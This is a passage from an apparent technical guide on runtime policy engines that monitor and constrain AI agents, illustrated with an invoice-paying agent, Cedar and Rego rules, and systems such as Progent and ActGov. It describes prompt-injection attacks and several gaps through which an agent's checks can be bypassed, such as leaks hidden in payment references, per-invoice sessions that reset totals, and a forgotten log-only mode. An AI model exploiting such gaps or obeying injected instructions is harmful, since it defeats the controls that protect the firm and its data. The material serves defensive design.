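| 3 | Reads the bank records | Read | Emails the supplier for the order number | Refused |
| 4 | Pays the invoice | Read | | |

Both traces contain the same email, with the same recipient and wording, but the monitor blocks it in the second trace because of an earlier step.

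The automaton cannot return to "Not read", so an agent that checked the bank records on Monday could never email a supplier again. The owner will therefore want to reset the state when a new run begins. That is safe only if the agent gets nothing from the old run, such as its notes or the earlier conversation. Otherwise the state has to carry over too.

Schneider warns that an automaton captures the intended rule only if its definition of sending includes every way to send a message, and that some of these may be hard to find. For example, an invoice agent that has read the bank records can send information from them to a supplier by putting it in a payment reference, which the supplier will see on a bank statement. The automaton above allows this because it treats a payment as "anything else". The owner could close this gap by also requiring the reference to be an invoice number and nothing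 more. The definition of reading must be just as complete, since somebody may have saved a copy of the bank records in the orders folder.

The owner can write and test each of the five limits as a separate automaton. Schneider shows that several monitors of this kind, running side by side, enforce all their rules together, because an action goes ahead only if every monitor permits it.

### Why secrecy is not a property of single traces

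The owner wants outsiders to learn nothing about the firm's finances, and limit (d) is a substitute for that goal. No monitor that checks each run separately can enforce the goal exactly. Schneider, drawing on a proof by McLean, explains that whether one run has leaked information depends on what would have happened in other runs.

Suppose the agent reads the account balance and then emails a supplier, "We will pay on Friday." If it would have written the same words whatever the balance, the supplier learns nothing about the balance. But if the agent writes "Friday" when the account holds more than 20,000 and "next month" when it holds less, a supplier who has noticed this pattern learns that the account holds more than 20,000. The trace is identical in both cases. The only difference is what the agent would have written in a run with a lower balance, which didn't take place.

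A monitor can get round this by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. Limit (d) does this, and as a result it blocks some harmless messages. Tracking where each piece of data came from can reduce the number of harmless messages blocked, but the result is still an approximation.

Secrecy also differs from safety because forbidding more actions can leak a secret but can never violate a safety property. If the owner adds a rule that no payment may take the balance below 1,000, a supplier who knows the rule and doesn't get paid can guess that the account is nearly empty.

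### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) describes monitors that can refuse an action, suppress it while the program continues, or insert an action that the program didn't request. Such a monitor can hold actions back, reporting each one to the program as successful, and carry them all out once it has confirmed that they form an acceptable sequence. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

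An owner may want the agent to follow every payment with an entry in the firm's ledger. This rule isn't a safety property, because a payment without an entry may still get one at the next step. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to forbid the payment, since the agent might stop before writing the entry. An edit automaton can instead queue the payment and tell the agent that it has gone through. The monitor releases the payment and the entry together once the agent writes the entry, and if the agent never does, the payment is never sent.

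Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every computable rule of a type they call a renewal property, as long as the rule permits doing nothing. An infinite trace obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes obey it. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, but some sensible rules fall outside them. Imagine that the agent always starts the next payment before recording the last one:

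pay 1, pay 2, record 1, pay 3, record 2, pay 4, record 3, …

Every payment gets its entry, but after the first step the ledger is never complete. A monitor that held payments until the ledger was complete would never release them. It could release each payment together with its entry, but that changes the order of the actions, so it works only if the owner doesn't care about the order.

A more serious limitation of holding actions back is that the monitor can simulate an action's success only if the program doesn't need the real result. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then block the email. Similarly, if the invoice agent needs the bank's confirmation number for the ledger entry, the payment has to happen first. Ray therefore concludes that a monitor in front of irreversible tool calls can't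 enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows each payment. This doesn't contradict the result on edit automata, which assumes that the payment can wait.

The owner can often avoid the problem by reversing the order. If the agent must write a ledger entry marked "pending" before it pays, the rule becomes "no payment without an earlier entry". This is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce just by refusing calls.

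Monitors that insert actions are also harder to combine. In *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017), Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues examined 25 monitors for Android apps and found some that work alone but fail together. When an app's screen closes, one monitor inserts a command to release the phone's media player, and another inserts a command to stop playback. If the release comes first, the player no longer accepts the stop command, and the app throws an error. Schneider's guarantee that monitors can run side by side covers only monitors that stop actions.

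### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Not every safety property can be enforced. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. It is a safety property because any violation shows in a finite prefix of the run, when the time runs out. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by terminating the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

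Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turn this observation into a general test by dividing actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can't prevent failures or the passage of time, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed, so it can enforce the rule.
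- A delivery must follow each request within three units of time. If three units pass without a delivery, nothing has gone wrong yet. The next tick of the clock violates the rule, and the monitor has no action to refuse.

A monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every trace (sequence of actions) that violates the rule must have a prefix that no later actions could repair and that ends in an action the monitor can prevent. Second, a program must be able to decide whether any finite trace can still lead to an acceptable one. Third, doing nothing must satisfy the rule.

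The invoice firm might want rules of both types. "No payment to a supplier for two days after its bank details change" is a sensible precaution against fraud, and a monitor can enforce it even if the details change in a system the monitor doesn't control. No monitor can enforce "Pay every invoice within 30 days" by refusing actions, although the rule looks like a firmer version of "pay every invoice eventually" and is formally a safety property. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes enforcement, which prevents a violation, from verification, which only reports one, and adaptation, which reduces the harm afterwards. For the 30-day rule, the owner would have to settle for a report, a remedy or a warning on day 25.

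A monitor may be able to prevent an action, insert it, do both, or do neither, so *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four groups. In the table below, the email and delay examples come from the paper, and the other two apply its scheme to the invoice agent.

| | Monitor can insert it | Monitor cannot insert it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can block it** | An entry in the firm's ledger | An email written by the agent |
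| **Monitor cannot block it** | A delay before a request | A change of price by a supplier |

In Schneider's model, a monitor can block any action but insert none, while in Ligatti and colleagues' model it can block or insert any action. In real systems, what a monitor can do varies from action to action, so an engineer has to work out which actions the monitor in a particular installation can block and which it can insert before knowing which rules it can enforce.

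An agent's inputs are harder to control than its actions. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that can close the channel through which an input arrives, or supply a default value if none comes. The sender still chooses the contents, so the owner's monitor can shut the mailbox but can't make a supplier send an honest invoice. The owner's limits are enforceable partly because they apply to the agent's actions and not the supplier's.

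### A policy function for agents

Kaptein and colleagues' paper of March 2026 puts rules for agents into a single form. Kaptein and colleagues treat each rule j as a function

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, with any details the firm has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the agent's execution path so far.
- s\* is the action it proposes to take next, including the arguments.
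- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents.

The function outputs the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the rule. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision later.

Of the owner's limits, the email rule relies on P. The daily limit and the rule about goods received rely on Σ, which has to contain the running total and the delivery book. Access control uses only A and the type of action, so in this scheme it is the function

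π = 0 if the type of s\* is on A's permitted list, and 1 otherwise

An engine that applies these functions can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and update them as the agent works, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. These values serve the same purpose as the states of Schneider's automaton. If every function returns only 0 or 1, and the engine refuses an action whenever one of them returns 1, the scheme is a security automaton with a longer list of inputs. It has the same limits, so it can't make the agent pay a bill either.

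The shared record is useful, but it must be up to date. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation in which updates can take a while to reach every check, and they accept that it may miss violations when many agents work at once. Suppose two agents have paid a total of 4,000 that day, and each proposes another 4,000 at the same moment. Both checks use the recorded total of 4,000 and permit the payment, so the day's total reaches 12,000. To enforce limit (c), the engine has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step.

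### Problems with the combined score

The functions can also return values between 0 and 1. For instance, the rule against leaks gives an outgoing message a higher score if the agent has read more sensitive data. The engine combines the scores of all the rules into

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

and decides from v whether to let the action pass, ask a person or stop the task. Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one rule. That is correct only if violations of the different rules are statistically independent.

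Suppose an action gets a score of 0.05 from each of twenty rules. Then v = 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. This assumes that violations of different rules are independent. Without that assumption, the true probability of violating at least one rule could, with the same scores, be anywhere from 0.05, if the action can only violate all twenty together, to 1, if it can never violate two at once. Independence is unlikely for the rules that matter most, because the same emails will tend to violate a rule against leaks, a rule on approval for outside messages and a rule separating two departments.

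The paper is inconsistent on this point. Kaptein and colleagues first state that v "does not grow artificially" with the number of rules, but they write in their list of open problems that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block. They also acknowledge that the scores in existing systems measure how serious a concern is, and that nobody has calibrated them as probabilities, so a combined score of 0.64 has no definite meaning. These problems disappear if every rule returns 0 or 1, because v is then 1 exactly when at least one rule returns 1. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be of this type.

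There is a separate flaw in how the firm measures its total risk. Kaptein and colleagues propose maximising the value of completed tasks while keeping the expected sum of their final scores below a budget B. A task's final score is the value of v at its last step. They argue that this reflects the whole path, since each function can take earlier steps into account. But their own rule against leaks returns zero unless the proposed step sends data outside, so the final score misses an earlier leak under this rule if the last step sends nothing out.

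An agent might read bank records with a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, email them to a stranger, and then write a ledger entry. If only this rule applies, the three steps score 0, 0.8 and 0. If the firm's intervention threshold is 0.9, the email goes out. The task's final score is 0, so the leak uses up none of the budget. A violated safety property stays violated whatever happens next, but the harmless last step returns the score to 0, as if the damage had been repaired. Using the highest score of any step as the final score would avoid this.

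Kaptein and colleagues say they present a conceptual framework, with no experiments. Two of the three list an affiliation with Kyvvu, whose product is their example of a working system. Agents in that product call the policy engine before each step. By the paper's own standard, this counts as enforcement only if an agent can't skip the call. The four inputs are a helpful checklist of what a rule may depend on, but there is no evidence yet that the scores and the risk budget improve decisions.

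### How far access control already uses history

Some forms of access control can enforce rules about sequences of actions, but the fixed permission lists that most firms use can't. Kaptein and colleagues argue that access control can't enforce such rules, though they say it ignores context "at least in most implementations."

Several older forms of access control use context or history. In the Chinese wall model, from 1989, a consultant may first open any client's files, but once she has read one bank's files she loses access to those of its competitors. Attribute-based access control can consider the time of day, the user's department or the size of a transaction. Usage control keeps checking after it grants access and can withdraw it when circumstances change, for instance after a set number of uses. Ligatti and colleagues list the Chinese wall among the policies that a monitor can enforce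 just by stopping a program, and Basin and colleagues class history-based access control in general as a safety property.

The Chinese wall is especially awkward for the argument because it is essentially the rule that Kaptein and colleagues call their clearest illustration of why an engine needs a shared record. Their rule stops an agent that has data from one side of an information barrier from touching the other side.

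Schneider makes the overlap more precise by describing access control as an automaton whose state is the table of who may do what. Actions that grant or remove a right change the table. The owner could enforce limit (d) this way by having the system remove the agent's right to email outsiders when the agent reads the bank records. This permits and refuses exactly the same traces as the two-state automaton, although each decision is just a lookup in a list of permissions.

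Access control and action policies therefore differ in degree, according to how much information the check uses. Some rules are hard to express as a table of rights. To write the cap of 5,000 as a plain list of permissions, an administrator would need a separate right for every possible amount. To remove the agent's email permission once it has read the bank records, some component must already be monitoring what the agent does. A firm whose existing access control supports attributes and permissions that change may be able to enforce several of the owner's limits without a product made for agents.

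## How a policy engine decides on a proposed action

Suppose an invoice for 4,800 arrives from Northgate, the firm's packaging supplier, and the agent proposes to pay it. The model writes a tool call to `pay_supplier` with a payee, an amount and an invoice number. Before the bank tool runs, a policy engine must decide whether the owner's rules allow the payment.

### One payment, from request to record

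Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Its policy component became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Agents reach their tools through a gateway, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the engine checks each call that passes through it. The Northgate payment would go through roughly these steps, which other engines share:

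1. The gateway intercepts the call before anything reaches the bank.
2. The engine reads the call's structure. It needs an amount that is a number, because it can't compare "about five thousand" with 5,000.
3. It collects facts that don't come from the model, such as whose account the agent is using, the time and, for some rules, what the agent did earlier.
4. It evaluates the rules that apply to this kind of call.
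5. If the rules disagree, it settles the conflict by a fixed procedure.
6. It returns a decision, and the gateway either forwards the call to the bank or sends the agent a refusal.
7. It records the call and the decision, ideally with the version of the rules in force.

Some policy engines can do more than allow or block a call. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification in which the engine can also modify a call, defer it until more information arrives, or demand further authorisation. The engine should also consider what the user asked for. For example, deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is the right action if the user wrote "clean up my test data". A fixed rule can't interpret that request, so a model or a person has to judge whether the action fits it.

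### The cap of 5,000 as a rule

Administrators write AgentCore's basic rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for permissions. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that specifies who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. With the names shortened, the owner could write limit (b) like this:

```
permit (
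  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource == Gateway::"firm-tools"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

For the payment of 4,800, the agent, function and gateway all match the scope, and the amount is at most 5,000. The rule applies, so the engine allows the call. For a payment of 5,200, the scope matches but the condition is false, so the rule doesn't apply. No rule forbids this payment, but Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, a principle called default deny. If the firm adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool.

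Default deny is weaker protection than it looks, because one matching permit is enough. Suppose an employee later adds a rule that lets the agent pay Northgate, a trusted supplier, and doesn't mention an amount. The agent can now pay Northgate 5,200, although nobody changed the original rule. The owner can prevent this by adding the cap as a ban:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
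  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource == Gateway::"firm-tools"
)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

In Cedar, a single matching ban overrides any number of permits. The order of the rules makes no difference.

| Rules in force | Pay Northgate 4,800 | Pay Northgate 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Denied, nothing permits it | Denied, nothing permits it |
| Permit up to 5,000 | Allowed | Denied, nothing permits it |
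| Permit up to 5,000, and permit for Northgate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both permits, and ban above 5,000 | Allowed | Denied by the ban |

The ban makes exceptions harder. No permit can override it, so if the owner wants to approve one payment of 8,000, she has to add an "unless" clause to the ban that describes the exception. That clause only stops the ban from applying, so she also needs a permit that covers the 8,000.

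### Which inputs the engine can trust

The model supplies the amount in the tool call, as it does every other argument. A rule can still restrict the amount safely, because the bank tool will pay exactly the figure that the engine checked, whatever the model's reason for choosing it. But a rule can't safely rely on an argument in which the model makes a claim about the world. Suppose a developer adds an argument called goods_received, and the owner's rule requires it to be true. A model that has read a forged invoice can write "true", and the condition will be met. To enforce limit (e), the engine has to get this fact from the delivery book.

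AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount only if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The status comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the tool call, and AWS points out that the rule confines it to permitted values. However, if the order already exists and the call only describes it, a model could write 50 for an order of 40, and the rule would allow the discount. To prevent this, the discount tool would have to look up the real order.

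The invoice agent has the same problem with payees. If pay_supplier takes both a name and an account number, a rule that checks only the name will approve a payment that names "Northgate" but goes to a thief's account. It is safer for the tool to accept only a supplier's identifier and look up the account number in the firm's own register.

AgentCore also applies its rules before the agent proposes an action. When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always block. This prevents wasted calls like those Alhindi's model made.

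### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar considers each request alone, so it can't enforce the daily total (c) or the email rule (d) unless another component supplies the history. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can test whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values occurred, or what the values add up to. The owner could write the email rule (d) as a ban on emailing outsiders if the agent has read bank records in the past 24 hours, the longest period AgentCore accepts.

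Running totals are easy to get wrong. Dogwood's log contains both requests and responses, and a rule can add up either with a change of one word. InfoQ reports AWS's example of three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. However, if the rule adds up requests, a failed payment may still use up part of the allowance, as it does in Shivakumar and colleagues' system.

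AWS's *Temporal policies* describes other details that affect limit (c):

- The engine includes the current request when it counts earlier requests of the same kind. An author who adds the proposed amount to the total would therefore count it twice.
- The history covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the harness starts a new session for each invoice, the total never builds up, and the agent can pay any number of invoices of 4,800.
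- Adding or changing a rule of this type ends all open sessions. An owner who edits such a rule at noon resets the day's total to zero.

The owner would need a harness that keeps one session open all day, and a second record of the total that covers all her agents and persists when the rules change.

Using Dogwood also means losing one of Cedar's main advantages. Cedar excludes loops and stored state so that a program can analyse a set of rules mathematically before anyone uses it, but AWS's analysis tools don't cover conditions about history. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A firm can keep this analysis for the single-payment cap by writing it in plain Cedar and using Dogwood only for limits (c) and (d).

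### Microsoft's toolkit and Rego

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a set of open-source packages whose policy engine keeps no memory between calls. Microsoft argues that this makes the engine easier to audit and to run in many copies, and reports that it decides 99% of calls in under a tenth of a millisecond. The engine accepts rules written in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a plain text format for settings. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to using the toolkit with another company's agents, shows YAML rules that each list an effect, some actions and the users they apply to. An engine set up this way can also steer the agent with advice instead of refusing an action.

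Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that many firms already use for their cloud software. The owner could write limit (b) in Rego as:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool.name == "pay_supplier"
  input.policy_target.value.amount <= 5000
}
```

Cedar has default deny built in, whereas a Rego author has to write it, as in the first line, and also decide how bans and permits combine. This makes Rego more flexible, but a reviewer has to check these choices in every Rego policy.

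The field names in the example come from the Agent Control Specification, a later module of the toolkit. Microsoft defines eight points, from an agent's startup to its shutdown, at which an engine can run a check. Before a tool call, the engine receives the tool's name and security labels, the arguments, a snapshot of the session, and any evidence from classifiers or other models. It can allow the call, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it.

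The engine has no memory, so the developer's software has to put earlier calls, running totals and approvals into the snapshot. If that software takes "the owner has approved this" from the conversation instead of from a record of approvals, an attacker could write that sentence and the engine would treat it as fact.

Microsoft advertises deterministic enforcement against all ten risks on a list by OWASP, a software security group. For one of them, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, its toolkit relies on a classifier that judges intent. The engine always makes the same decision for the same classifier score, but the score is a model's estimate and may be wrong. AgentCore's rules can use such scores too, for instance to forbid a message if a filter is more than 70% confident that it contains violence.

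### Policies that a model drafts

An invoice agent does much the same job every day, so its owner can write its rules once. A general assistant might summarise emails and then book flights, and a single policy covering both tasks would permit more than either one needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft a policy for each task, and ordinary software then enforces it.

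A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet the rule's conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's rules, starting with those that forbid calls, and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, Progent blocks the call.

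In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the drafting model proposes permission to read emails, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent finds the account name, the drafting model restricts posts to that account. One of the emails then contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the drafting model might follow it and propose permission to send email.

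Progent has two protections against this. The model first decides whether the policy needs an update without seeing what the tool returned, since that text may be hostile. If it does propose an update, a solver compares the new policy with the old one. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A call is in A(P) if no ban matches it and at least one permit does. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ allows and the old policy P doesn't. If there is no such call, then

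A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and Progent applies the update automatically, because it can only remove permissions. Any other update needs approval.

Some updates remove certain permissions and add others, so that neither policy contains the other. The paper's overview describes an expansion as a strictly larger set, which would leave these cases out, but the formal definition and the algorithm send them to approval as well. Suppose the current policy lets the invoice agent pay Northgate up to 5,000:

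| Proposed policy | A call it removes | A call it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Northgate up to 4,800 | 5,000 to Northgate | None | Applied automatically |
| Pay Northgate or Eastgate up to 5,000 | None | 3,000 to Eastgate | Needs approval |
| Pay any supplier up to 1,000 | 4,000 to Northgate | 500 to Eastgate | Needs approval |

If the approver refuses the last update, the old policy stays in force, including the permission to pay Northgate 4,000 that the update would have removed.

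Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It doesn't ensure that the first policy was right or that an approver will refuse a bad request.

An organisation can also write fixed rules, and Progent checks the drafted policy only if none of them matches. The owner should therefore write her cap as a fixed ban on payments above 5,000. If she wrote it as a fixed permission to pay up to 5,000, a payment of 4,800 to a stranger would match it, and Progent would never check the stricter policy for the task. Under this procedure, a drafted rule can permit a call that no fixed rule mentions, so only the fixed bans are guaranteed to hold. This contradicts the paper's claim that the combined rules can't allow more than the fixed rules do.

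### How well Progent worked

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi also used, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

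The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the improvement in these two results came entirely from the policies the model drafted, not from the solver. Most of it came from the first draft. When the researchers kept the first policy unchanged for the whole task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When they refused every expansion, the rate was slightly below 1.0%. The rate was zero with a person reviewing each policy, but the researchers assumed this reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or accept an attacker's address.

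Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, the kind that would need approval. How often an agent would need approval also depends on how many times its policy changes during a task. At that rate, an agent whose policy changes ten times per task would need an average of six approvals for every ten tasks.

The main experiments used gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to draft policies. Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack success rate stayed below 5% whichever model drafted the policies. The newer agents were less vulnerable even without the defence. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

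Shi and colleagues also added instructions to the attacks for the drafting model to permit the attacker's tools, which raised the success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. A forged invoice for 4,800 from an approved supplier is the same kind of attack.

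### Using a model only to classify

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower role. Before deployment, a model proposes rules, a solver checks them and an administrator reviews them. The rules then stay fixed. While the agent works, a model only fills in a short form about each proposed call, and every field has a fixed list of possible values. For a payment, one field might give the source of the account number as "user", "supplier register" or "email". Ordinary software fills in the fields that need no interpretation, such as whether the tool sends anything outside the firm. A program then applies the rules to the completed form.

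The lists are finite, so the solver can cover every possible form in advance. For each safety requirement, it searches for a form r and a decision v that satisfy

r is a valid form ∧ the rules give decision v for r ∧ (r, v) breaks the requirement

If the checker finds a form for which the rules break the requirement, the model has to revise the rules. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every form. The proof doesn't cover how the model fills in the form. If the model marks an account number as coming from the supplier register when it came from an email, the rules will approve the wrong payment even though they are applied correctly.

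Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the four models they tested.

| | AgentDojo: tasks done without an attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks done without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
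|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent kept most of the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, where it did better than ActGov, but lost nearly three quarters of it on AgentDyn. Drafting a tight policy from the user's request works poorly when you can't tell from the request what the task will involve. Both defences also had less to prevent than in Shi and colleagues' experiments, because this model resisted most attacks even without a defence.

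The comparison favours ActGov because its rules came from half of the attack cases in the same benchmark and people reviewed them over ten rounds. Each case pairs a task with an attack, so the same tasks and attacks could appear in both halves. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A firm would therefore need to develop the rules on its own work and repeat the process when that work changes.

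### Permissions that carry duties

Every rule described so far leads to a decision about a call, but businesses also have rules about what must happen after they allow something, such as "enter each payment in the ledger within an hour". In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built AgenticRei, a prototype engine for such rules. Deontic logic is the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. AgenticRei's policies contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations that come with a permission, and dispensations that release someone from an obligation.

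One example is an agent that makes payments for a financial company. A prohibition stops it from making high-value payments on its own. A permission with higher priority lets it make them if it presents an approval from the treasury department. This permission carries an obligation to file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days, which a dispensation removes for exempt customers.

Cedar can express the payment decision in a policy like this, although Joshi and colleagues argue that engines such as Cedar can't express the policy. A Cedar ban could have an exception for calls whose signed token contains the treasury's approval. With a matching permit, it would allow and refuse the same payments. Cedar does lack the obligation. It also can't record that one rule takes priority over another, which an auditor might want to see.

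Before the agent receives the result of its payment, AgenticRei registers the agent's obligation to file a report. It raises an alarm if the deadline passes without one, but it can't make the agent file it, for the reason Schneider gave about sellers who do nothing. The prototype decides each call in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates checking signed approvals.

AgentSpec, another language for writing agents' rules, has no obligations of this kind. Joshi and colleagues describe it as a lightweight language of triggers and predicates for agents that write code, control robots or drive vehicles. For limit (b), the trigger would be a call to pay_supplier, and the predicate would test whether the amount is above 5,000. Cedar divides a rule in much the same way, into a scope and a condition.

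### Rules that differ from what their author meant

An engine will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, and even experts make mistakes in short examples. AWS's guide to Cedar sets a refund limit of "$500 or less" but writes the condition as an amount below 500, so the rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Joshi and colleagues' payments policy has a larger error. They describe the duty to file a report as applying to payments above a threshold, but the permission that imposes the duty checks only for treasury approval, so even an approved payment of 50 would require a report. No other rule in the policy permits payments, so the agent couldn't pay 50 without treasury approval.

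AgentCore lets administrators describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar, though AWS warns that the description must be clear and unambiguous. One program checks that the translation refers only to tools and arguments that exist. A solver then looks for logical errors. In AWS's examples, it can find:

- a rule that never applies, because it requires a customer to have gold and platinum status at once
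- a rule that always applies, because it covers orders of at least 100 items and orders of fewer than 100
- a permit for gold customers' refunds below $100 that has no effect, because another rule forbids their refunds below $500

The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In another of AWS's examples, a shop doesn't allow bulk discounts on limited editions. An administrator adds a condition so that this ban covers only orders of more than 200 items. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the rule is longer and looks stricter. For example, it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused.

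It couldn't catch the $500 slip, because a limit below 500 is as logical as a limit of 500 or less. Only someone who knows which limit was intended can notice the mistake, and the simplest way to find it is to test amounts near the boundary. For limit (b), the owner could try 4,999, 5,000 and 5,001. She should also try a negative amount, since −6,000 satisfies the cap and the bank tool might treat it as a transfer in the other direction.

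### Trial runs and policy versions

A rule can do what its author intended and still block work the author forgot about. AgentCore can therefore run a new rule on real traffic without enforcing it. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine evaluates the new rule on each call and logs the result, while the existing rules continue to decide. It also counts the calls whose outcome the new rule would have changed. If the owner tries a payment cap of 3,000 for two weeks and the count reaches 14, she can look at those payments before she enforces the cap.

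AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a rule that can never apply would also produce a zero, so the owner should include some test payments that the rule ought to refuse. A trial also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and Ray's experiment suggests this may matter.

A trial can miscount refusals when a rule depends on past actions. Suppose the owner tests the daily limit (c) with a rule that adds up completed payments, and the agent makes three payments of 4,000. The rule would have refused the third, but the payment goes through during the trial, so the recorded total reaches 12,000. The log then marks a later payment of 1,500 as one the rule would refuse. If the rule had been in force, the total would have been 8,000 and the 1,500 payment would have been allowed.

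AgentCore has a separate logging mode for the whole engine, which overrides the settings of individual rules. If someone leaves the engine in that mode after a trial, it enforces nothing, even though each rule's status is still "active". Attempting a payment of 5,001 that should fail would reveal this at once.

The rules will change, so a record of decisions is of little use without the version of the rules that applied to each one. If the owner lowers the cap to 3,000 in June, an auditor who finds a payment of 4,800 from May needs to know that the cap was 5,000 at the time. AgenticRei stores a hash of its policies with each decision. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The firm still has to keep the old policies, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

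AgenticRei's log records the names of the attributes the engine considered but not their values, so an auditor can't reproduce the decision from the log alone. Errico specifies a fuller record, a tamper-evident receipt that links the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. Fuller records are also riskier to keep, because a history of an agent's calls contains much of the firm's confidential data. The owner has to decide who may read that history and how long to keep it.

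The time of a decision doesn't reliably show which version of the policy was applied, because AgentCore takes a few seconds to apply a change. A payment made just after the owner lowers the cap may still go through under the old cap.

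## Where the check sits and which actions it sees

A policy engine can decide only on actions that reach it. The gateway in the last example receives the request to pay Northgate 4,800 because the invoice agent can use the bank tool only through the gateway. If the agent also has a tool that runs commands on the firm's computer, some of its actions will bypass the gateway. Where engineers put the enforcement point therefore determines which actions it covers and what it can read about them.

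### Four positions for a check

A gateway like AgentCore's sits on the network between the harness and the tools, and it can read the payee and the amount in each tool call. Errico notes that the gateway doesn't get the user's original request or the model's reasoning unless the harness sends them.

The harness can also do the checking. Many harnesses compare each tool call with the user's permission settings before running it. A developer can instead add a separate policy engine inside the harness's program, as Progent does. According to Errico, code in this position has the fullest view, including the conversation and the agent's memory. However, it covers only the tools that the developer has connected to it.

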